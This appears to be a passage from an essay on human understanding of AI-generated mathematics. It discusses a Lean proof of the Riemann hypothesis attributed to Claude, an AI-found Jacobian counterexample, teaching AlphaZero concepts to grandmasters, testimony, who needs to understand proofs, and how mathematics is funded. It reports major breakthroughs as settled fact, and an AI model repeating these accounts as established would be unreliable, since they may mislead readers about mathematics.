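Even so, some mathematicians wouldn't call it a proof. Cutts recalls that a year earlier Jordan Ellenberg had said of a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists." Ellenberg thinks proofs are for producing understanding, so he and Teller could agree on every fact about the code and still use the word "proof" differently. The guides are now meant to provide the understanding Ellenberg wants.

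In one way, people understood Appel and Haken's proof better than they understood the Riemann proof. They knew its plan from the start, and the cases they couldn't survey were repetitive, so nobody expected to find a deep idea in them. Most of the new ideas in the Riemann proof were in Claude's code. But because those ideas are there to be found, people may have a better chance of learning something from it. Twenty years of work on the four-colour theorem still left 633 cases, and Georges Gonthier's formal proof in 2005 made the result more certain without explaining it.

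### The Jacobian counterexample

A short result can be opaque too, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes this one by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and for this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, some polynomial map undoes the original.

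In July 2026, Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. It consists of three polynomials, and checking it only requires showing that their Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map they define sends two different points to the same place. Weinreich (2026) says in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that the example is easy to verify by hand but that it is much harder to see where it came from. The example is short, so its length can't explain this difficulty.

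Tao then published a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog. This looks like a good example of a person extracting what an AI system had found and passing it on, but Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, doesn't accept it. He points out that, as Tao disclosed, the digestion itself reported ideas that AI had generated while Tao was writing the post. Weinreich compares this to a novice playing two chess grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws, but he is only relaying the grandmasters' moves.

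The comparison leaves out what the messenger can learn. The chess trick works even if the novice learns nothing, but someone who writes an explanation of a counterexample, checks it and answers readers' questions will usually learn a good deal. The explanation can also teach its readers, no matter who first thought of it. One could test this by asking them to do something new, such as predict which changes would spoil the counterexample.

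Weinreich reports that tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week. That would normally be excellent evidence that people had understood the idea, but AI had sped up the writing of many of them, so it is hard to tell how much of the understanding was human.

He also argues that writing a proof yourself creates mental structures that reading one can't replace. Many mathematicians would recognise this from experience, and it is a good reason for students to keep writing proofs. But people can still learn from proofs they haven't written, as mathematicians have learned from Euler's.

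### After OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October results tested whether people could learn from AI-written mathematics in bulk. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and checked that they were internally consistent, adding "not that I understood any of them". Hadari and Koberda report that mathematicians soon began holding seminars on individual results and tools, writing their own expositions and looking for generalisations. Mathematicians normally absorb new work this way, but OpenAI had released far more than they could absorb at once.

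One of OpenAI's results ruled out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. The generalized Riemann hypothesis would also rule them out, but nobody had proved it. On 19 October Tao published a sketch of the proof. The next day he proposed an experiment in which people would explore the new argument through an old problem about the "tenth discriminant". *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao 2026) presents the experiment as a way to use AI to enhance human understanding "rather than substitute for it".

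That problem comes from the question of Gauss's that Heegner solved. In some number systems, factorisation into primes is unique, as it is for ordinary whole numbers, but in others it isn't. With numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Exactly nine of the systems that come from square roots of negative numbers have unique factorisation. A tenth would be closely connected with a Siegel zero. Mathematicians have long known that there is no tenth, so the main reason to work through this case again would be to learn how the new argument works.

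Alpöge apparently learned something from the same result. By his own account, he recognised OpenAI's argument as a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov had developed for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. In early October he began trying to extend the method with Claude, and six weeks later they had their proof. If that is right, a person took an idea from an AI system's proof, saw what it had in common with older mathematics and used it on a much harder problem. These abilities are on Avigad's list, and they are better evidence of transfer than a blog post or a well-attended talk. However, Alpöge is an exceptional number theorist and had Claude's help, so a typical reader of OpenAI's October papers would probably learn much less from them.

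### Teaching chess grandmasters

The most direct experiment on whether experts can learn an AI system's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself rather than from human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

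Researchers looked for patterns in the internal numbers of AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept only the patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

The teaching had three stages. Each grandmaster first chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four concepts. Then he saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and calculations. Finally, he chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to him.

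All four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each stage had only 12 or 16 positions, so a gain of 6 points is just one more position. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from a general feel for its style. Still, the study is some evidence that experts can learn things from a machine that no person had taught it.

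The results of Schut and colleagues don't show that people can learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers had discarded the patterns that a weaker network couldn't learn. People may struggle with those patterns too.

The grandmasters could succeed by choosing a good move, even if they couldn't say why it was good. A mathematician who has a reliable feeling for which lemma to try has learned something valuable, but she also has to prove the lemma and explain it to others. In other ways, mathematics may be easier than chess to learn from a machine, because Claude can answer questions in English and use terms that mathematicians already know, whereas AlphaZero could only show the grandmasters moves.

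### Whether a clear explanation shows understanding

If an AI system eventually writes a lucid account of the Riemann proof, the account will help people whether or not the system understands the proof. The account might also be evidence that the system does understand it. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) gives a reason to think so. He asks readers to predict the next symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook. A mathematician can see from the passage that the symbol must stand for a point, but to know which point, she has to read the previous page and follow the geometry. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting text must have some sort of understanding.

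The argument works for easier mathematics too. If a text about sums of two squares broke off at "85 = 7² + 6² = 9² + …", a system that had never seen this example would have to work out the rest or notice the pattern. The conclusion depends on the text being new to the system, because a system could predict the next line of a famous textbook by remembering it, and the gigantic lookup table could predict everything. "Some sort of understanding" may also be much less than a mathematician's understanding.

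A clear explanation is good evidence of understanding only when the system couldn't have copied it and can also answer questions it doesn't already answer. For example, one could ask the system for a version that avoids a certain lemma, or ask which step would fail first under a weaker assumption. Examiners ask students questions like these to check that they haven't just memorized the explanation.

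Even then, the explanation might come from a different system. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and the last two come from companies that had no part in finding the proof. A good guide would show something about the systems that helped write it, but almost nothing about what the model that found the proof understood at the time.

Hadari and Koberda similarly argue that a sophisticated explanation in a paper used to be a sign that its author understood the work, but that it no longer shows by itself that the person who submitted the paper understands anything.

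An explanation can also be clear and wrong, or describe a different argument from the one Lean verified. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. A reader could feel that she understood the written version while relying on steps that nobody had checked. The early version of the Riemann proof avoided this risk only because it had no written explanation. The guides reintroduce the risk, so it helps that Rubinstein and Adriazola say which steps they haven't proved.

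### Taking a machine's word for it

Most people's knowledge of mathematics rests on testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something because someone else says so. If a reliable source that you have good reason to trust tells you that the Riemann hypothesis is true, you can come to know that it is true. It is much less clear that you can come to understand through testimony why it is true.

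The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that one person can't give understanding directly to another, although a good teacher can create the conditions in which it develops. Hills's account of understanding implies something similar. Suppose Claude tells a student that the hypothesis is true because certain sums over the primes never rise too high. She may believe this for excellent reasons, and it may be correct, but she can't yet explain the connection or use it in another case. She knows a little more than someone who has heard only that the hypothesis is true, and perhaps, in a thin sense, she knows why it is true.

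If she then works through the three steps, she uses Claude's words differently, as a guide to where to look. She doesn't have to trust Claude at all for the reflection step, because she can see for herself that a zero on one side of the line would require another on the opposite side. Students learn from human teachers in the same way, so for this purpose it doesn't matter much whether Claude understands the proof or merely produces the right words.

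The boundary between the two cases isn't sharp. A student might understand how the reflection and analysis steps lead to the theorem but accept the arithmetic on testimony, and so understand the proof only partially. Mathematicians are in the same position whenever they use a theorem whose proof they have never read.

A result that people accept on a machine's word can also help them understand other things. Yates notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Gary Miller and Eric Bach proved one that assumes the generalized version and concerns the test used in the Miller–Rabin primality check. If that hypothesis is true, any large odd number n that isn't prime must fail the test for some starting number no greater than 2(log n)². A 100-digit number that passes for every starting number up to that limit, which is at most about 106,000,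 must therefore be prime.

Before November 2026, someone who ran all those tests could conclude only that if the generalized hypothesis was true, then n was prime. Now she can conclude that n is prime. She may understand exactly how this follows from the hypothesis, even if her only reason for accepting the hypothesis is that a machine has checked 17 million lines of Lean.

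## Whose understanding is needed for which purpose

A primality test that relies on the generalized Riemann hypothesis works whether or not anybody understands a proof of the hypothesis. But a person or an AI system would have to understand much of the proof to extend it.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) separates two reasons for wanting people to understand things. Sometimes people need understanding to do a task. For example, an engineer may have to understand why a program fails before she can repair it. If an AI system could repair it more reliably alone, that reason would disappear. In other cases, understanding is itself the goal. Someone who studies an AI-written proof out of curiosity wants to understand it herself, and a machine's understanding of the proof doesn't give her that.

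### Accepting and applying a theorem

The experts who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean didn't need to understand why it worked, but they did have to understand the formal statement. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can be wrong. The theorem states that if n is greater than 2, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This assumes that the natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. So if someone forgets to exclude 0 from the formal statement, Lean will accept a proof that the statement is false.

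An AI system could probably catch this slip. But if no person read the statement, people would be trusting the system's account of what had been proved. That may be reasonable if the system has a good record, so even here human understanding is a safeguard that people could choose to give up.

Applying a theorem likewise requires understanding what it states and when it holds, but not its proof. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) mentions AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system that found faster ways to multiply small matrices. Its best-known method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications of single numbers, where the previous best took 49. The method is valid only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and would give wrong answers for ordinary numbers. A person or a machine could check that the arithmetic is modulo 2 before using it.

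### Finding further results and choosing questions

In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any properly stated mathematical problem. (Logicians have proved that no such machine is possible.) Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, uses Rav's work to explain that the machine's users would miss the methods, constructions and connections to other problems found in proofs, because it would give them only a verdict.

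Whoever reuses a proof's methods has to understand them, but that could be an AI system rather than a person. Moradifam reports that early in 2026, two AI systems together produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Sothanaphan then translated it into an ordinary argument. The translation helped people reuse the ideas, as Alpöge reused OpenAI's argument about Siegel zeros, but another AI system might have been able to reuse them from the Lean proof alone.

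*The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a conversation between two mathematicians, discusses the extreme case. Its "Solved Axiom" is that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together. Neither mathematician thinks this is true today. If it became true, nobody would need human understanding to prove theorems.

Choosing definitions takes more foresight. In 1967 David Kazhdan introduced a condition on groups called Property (T). Hadari and Koberda say that the condition looks obscure at first but has consequences throughout mathematics. In 1973, for example, Grigory Margulis used it to construct expanders, networks that have few links but are hard to cut in two. Most possible definitions have no interesting consequences, so picking a good one takes understanding. In August 2026, Collas wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that no AI system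 yet chose definitions this way, but that he knew of nothing that would prevent one from doing so.

Whether a person has to choose the definitions and questions depends on the aim. If the aim is better technology, a machine can judge a definition by what it leads to. If people want answers to questions they care about, their understanding matters more, because what they want to know depends on what they already understand. Nobody could have wondered where the zeros of the zeta function lie without first learning what the function is. An AI system might learn to predict which questions a mathematician would enjoy, much as a streaming service predicts which films she would like, but if people stopped learning mathematics, they would soon have no such tastes to predict.

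### Taking responsibility for a result

In 2011 Edward Nelson announced a proof that the usual axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Klowden and Tao recall that when others pointed out a subtle flaw, Nelson readily accepted it and withdrew the claim. He could do so because he understood both his argument and the objection.

Collas contrasts this kind of arrangement with the manuscript on ten open problems that OpenAI published in August 2026. He approves of the decision not to claim human authorship, but complains that the manuscript names nobody readers could write to. One of the ten solutions relied on an unrefereed preprint with typographical errors, so readers might well have had questions.

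A good enough AI system could answer those questions and repair the proof. Collas calls responsibility for correctness "the cheap half", which machines can now take on, and says the other half is reading, repairing and teaching the result. But people also hold someone responsible so that someone can lose a reputation, pay compensation or change how things are done. At present that has to be a person or an organisation, and Zhu and colleagues argue that whoever is responsible needs enough understanding for the job, along with the evidence and authority to act. A student who puts her name to an AI-written proof that she can't assess has none of these. She is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system she didn't control.

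### Teaching

When the purpose is teaching, the learner has to end up understanding the mathematics, whether the teacher is a person, a machine or a book.

AI systems can help or hinder students' learning. In one of two 2025 studies cited by Zhu and colleagues, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave secondary-school pupils unrestricted help from a chatbot while they practised mathematics. These pupils later did worse without the chatbot than pupils who had never had it. In the other study, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that students learned well from a carefully structured AI tutor. Kontorovich compares using AI for homework to using a forklift to lift weights in a gym. A forklift is useful when the goal is to load a lorry, but not when the goal is to get stronger.

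Kontorovich also assumes that most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people. His main evidence is that online lessons were unpopular during the Covid pandemic, even though human teachers gave them. Koberda isn't convinced, because a future AI system might be better company than any teacher. The pandemic lessons do show that people dislike learning through a screen, but this only partly supports Kontorovich's assumption.

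The table sets out who has to understand what for each purpose.

| Purpose | Example | What someone or something must understand | Who or what must understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a theorem | The Riemann hypothesis | The formal statement, but not the proof | A person, or a machine that people trust to read the statement |
| Applying it | AlphaTensor's matrix methods | What the result states and when it holds | A person or a machine |
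| Finding further results | Alpöge's use of OpenAI's argument | The methods in the proof | A person or a machine |
| Choosing questions and definitions | Property (T) | What is likely to prove fruitful or interesting | People, if the questions are to be theirs; otherwise either |
| Taking responsibility | Nelson's withdrawn proof | Enough to answer objections and put things right | At present, a person or an organisation |
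| Teaching | Pupils who practised with a chatbot | The mathematics being taught | Always the learner; the teacher need not |

As machines improve, people could hand over more and more of the work of teaching mathematics. But learners would still need to understand the mathematics themselves, because a lesson fails if only the machine understands it.

### Understanding that belongs to the recipient

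Zhu and colleagues generalise this point, writing that understanding can be valuable "because it belongs to the recipient". An AI system's discovery doesn't by itself make any person understand it, so human understanding keeps this value even if machines become better at every task.

This argument shows that nobody else's understanding can replace mine, but it doesn't show that mine is worth having. If I count the tiles on my bathroom floor, no machine can have that knowledge for me, but it is worth almost nothing. So "because" is too strong, and something other than belonging to the recipient has to explain why some understanding is valuable.

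Zhu and colleagues say that understanding helps people to act effectively, though machines may eventually do this better. They say it also helps people to work out what they want, lets them govern themselves together, and can be worth having for its own sake. In one of their examples, a community's representatives need to understand who would benefit from a public investment and who would bear the risks. An expert system that is right about the engineering can't settle the matter for them, because they also have to decide which risks are acceptable.

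These are good reasons for most people to understand some mathematics. Someone who doesn't realize that a doubled risk can still be small will find it hard to decide whether to take a drug, however good the advice she gets. But they are weaker reasons to understand a chain of a thousand theta lifts, since hardly any personal or political choice depends on it. At the frontier of mathematics, the case for human understanding rests mostly on the idea that it is worth having for its own sake. Zhu and colleagues accept that this case depends on what people want to understand, and that nobody needs to comprehend every discovery.

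Kontorovich makes a stronger claim, that mathematics is valuable only insofar as it exists in human brains. He asks what the point would be of having AI write thousands of moving stories that nobody ever read, and who would pay the electricity bill. Koberda points out that this argument is weak because an unread theorem, unlike an unread story, could still help people if an AI system used it to develop a new technology.

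### Epistemic stewardship

Hadari and Koberda make a different case for keeping human mathematics going. They imagine a future in which people can never again contribute to frontier research, even with AI's help, and perhaps can't follow it even when a superintelligent system explains it. They ask why a society should still support people who do mathematics.

A common answer is that people should govern their own intellectual lives, which includes choosing what to investigate and whom to trust. Hadari and Koberda agree that self-government matters, but say this answer leaves open why it matters. They give several further reasons, one of which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that you aren't free if you live at the mercy of a master, even a kind one. Similarly, a community that can't question or replace the systems it relies on has lost some of its freedom, even if the systems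 are never wrong.

The reason they find strongest is what they call intergenerational epistemic stewardship. In outline:

1. Human flourishing is an end in itself, and it includes developing and using one's capacities for thought, imagination and judgement.
2. Taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even if someone else already knows the answers.
3. Present generations have a duty to preserve the conditions in which future people can develop these capacities.
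4. People learn to take part in intellectual life through something like an apprenticeship, which each generation has to pass on deliberately.

So present generations should not let the institutions and traditions that make this possible die out.

Hadari and Koberda add a practical worry. AI can now do the tasks that trained earlier generations of experts, such as working through problems and writing a thesis. If the tradition disappeared, people couldn't assume that AI systems could bring it back.

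Stewardship differs from treating mathematicians as an "intellectual reserve", a phrase that Koberda and Kontorovich take from Etingof and Gerovitch. A reserve is worth keeping only if people might someday need it, whereas stewardship would make sense even if the machines never failed, because its purpose is to give future people the chance to think for themselves.

An obvious objection is that future people could have a flourishing intellectual life without mathematics, for example by studying history or composing music. Koberda raises a similar point with Kontorovich, asking why anyone would choose mathematics, with all its frustrations, once AI had explored every path. Kontorovich replies that studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think clearly. He cites Abraham Lincoln, who said that he had studied Euclid until he could give any proposition in the first six books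 at sight, because he wanted to know what it meant to demonstrate something. This is weak evidence, since Lincoln is only one example and Euclid is far from current research. A better reply may be that stewardship should leave future people the choice of doing mathematics, which they would not have if the tradition had died out.

The argument also leaves open how much mathematics to preserve. Hadari and Koberda say it doesn't require people to continue producing frontier results, or universities to keep their present departments, journals and rewards. A few hundred good teachers might be enough to keep the tradition alive, which wouldn't reassure most of today's mathematicians.

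### The comparison with chess

Chess players have already lived through something like this. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, and computers have improved ever since. People still play, and *Lessons from Chess* (Leykekhman, 2026) finds that human chess has in many respects flourished. The mathematician and chess master Olle Häggström explains why in *On chess and mathematics* (2026). Amateurs play because they enjoy it, so handing their games to a machine would be pointless. Fans want to see how a grandmaster reacts to a surprising sacrifice, and have hardly any interest in games between machines.

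In *Centaur Math* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says that we still enjoy watching two people play chess even though machines play better, but he doubts that we would enjoy watching mathematicians who were worse than a machine. Mathematics has occasionally been a contest, however. *Math after AI* (2026) notes that Italian mathematicians of the sixteenth century won jobs in equation-solving duels, so they kept the formula for cubic equations secret. The Mathematical Olympiad is a contest today, and could survive AI as chess tournaments have.

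Research is more like correspondence chess, in which players take days or weeks over a move. Nobody can stop them from consulting a computer, so the rules allow it. In the 2022 world championship, every game was drawn except ten that a player left unfinished when he died, which the organisers awarded to his opponents. The other 126 games were all draws, and ten players shared the title. Häggström says that computers have killed this form of chess in spirit. Mathematicians also work for weeks in private, so a research culture that depended on nobody using AI would be just as hard to police.

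*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* cites other differences between mathematics and chess: mathematics is infinite, people didn't make up its rules, and no algorithm can settle every question in it. A large enough computer could in principle play perfect chess, but there will always be more mathematics to do. That is true for machines as well as people, so it doesn't show that anyone will need human mathematicians.

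For mathematicians, the most important difference from chess is that far more people earn a good living from mathematics. Häggström reports that the number of chess players who earn a decent income from prizes and appearance fees is often put at under a hundred, with several thousand more barely getting by on coaching and writing. If mathematics became a pastime like chess, most mathematicians' jobs would disappear. The programmer Fernando Borretti doubts that many people would continue for love alone. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, he writes that very few people can keep up any activity for long without feeling useful or gaining status. Chess players get status from ratings and tournaments, so mathematicians who worked for pleasure might need something similar.

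### Public money

According to Häggström, taxpayers support mathematics mainly because it is useful to engineers, scientists and economists. People who cross a bridge want it to stay up and don't care who did the calculations. So if AI does better mathematics at a lower cost, society has little reason to pay people for it. Governments also fund pure mathematics with no obvious use, but he thinks they would pay almost nothing for it if mathematics as a whole weren't so useful. He doesn't expect an appeal to beauty to win funding either. People already object to subsidies for opera because its audience is small, and the audience for a beautiful new proof may be a few dozen specialists.

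Mathematicians often defend their funding with economic figures. Collas cites a study that credits the mathematical sciences with £495 billion of economic output and 4.2 million jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023. He warns that such studies measure the activity mathematics makes possible. If AI systems supplied the same mathematics, most of that activity could continue, so the figures support Häggström's argument at least as well as the mathematicians'.

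Collas replies that mathematicians have been "funded as if theorems were the product", when the product was human understanding. He says research finds that the returns to basic science lie mainly in people and what they have learned. This was probably true when only trained people could turn results into anything useful, but it is weaker evidence about a world in which machines can do that too.

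*Math after AI* replies that nobody can tell in advance which mathematics will be useful. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that no one had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Public-key cryptography now depends on number theory, and satellite navigation has to correct for relativity. Such uses can take decades to appear, so it would also take decades to find out whether AI systems were as good as people at curiosity-driven research. That is a good reason not to dismiss human mathematicians soon. But the argument treats their understanding as a means to useful results, so it would no longer apply if AI systems turned out to be as good at this research.

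Kontorovich argues that even if all outside funding for human research disappeared, students would still want to learn to think deeply and would pay universities to teach them, so universities would still need people who know a lot of mathematics. The University of Chicago reportedly considered replacing much of its language teaching with ChatGPT, and he asks why anyone would pay tuition for that. He expects universities that keep their mathematicians to do better over time. Koberda fears that if enough universities made the mistake of letting theirs go at once, the mathematical tradition might not recover.

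Governments and charities could also pay for understanding directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest funding people to make discoveries comprehensible and to preserve expertise, even when this adds nothing to the machines' output. The Simons Foundation's *letter from the president* (2026) gives two reasons for supporting mathematics: it provides tools for understanding nature, and exploring it enriches people's lives. The second reason would still hold however good the machines became, but a private foundation can act on it more easily than a finance ministry.

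*Math after AI* points out that states began to pay for pure research only from the seventeenth century onwards, with the royal academies and research universities. Pierre de Fermat earned his living in the law, and Isaac Newton spent his later career at the Royal Mint. People did mathematics without research grants in their day, but there were far fewer mathematicians.
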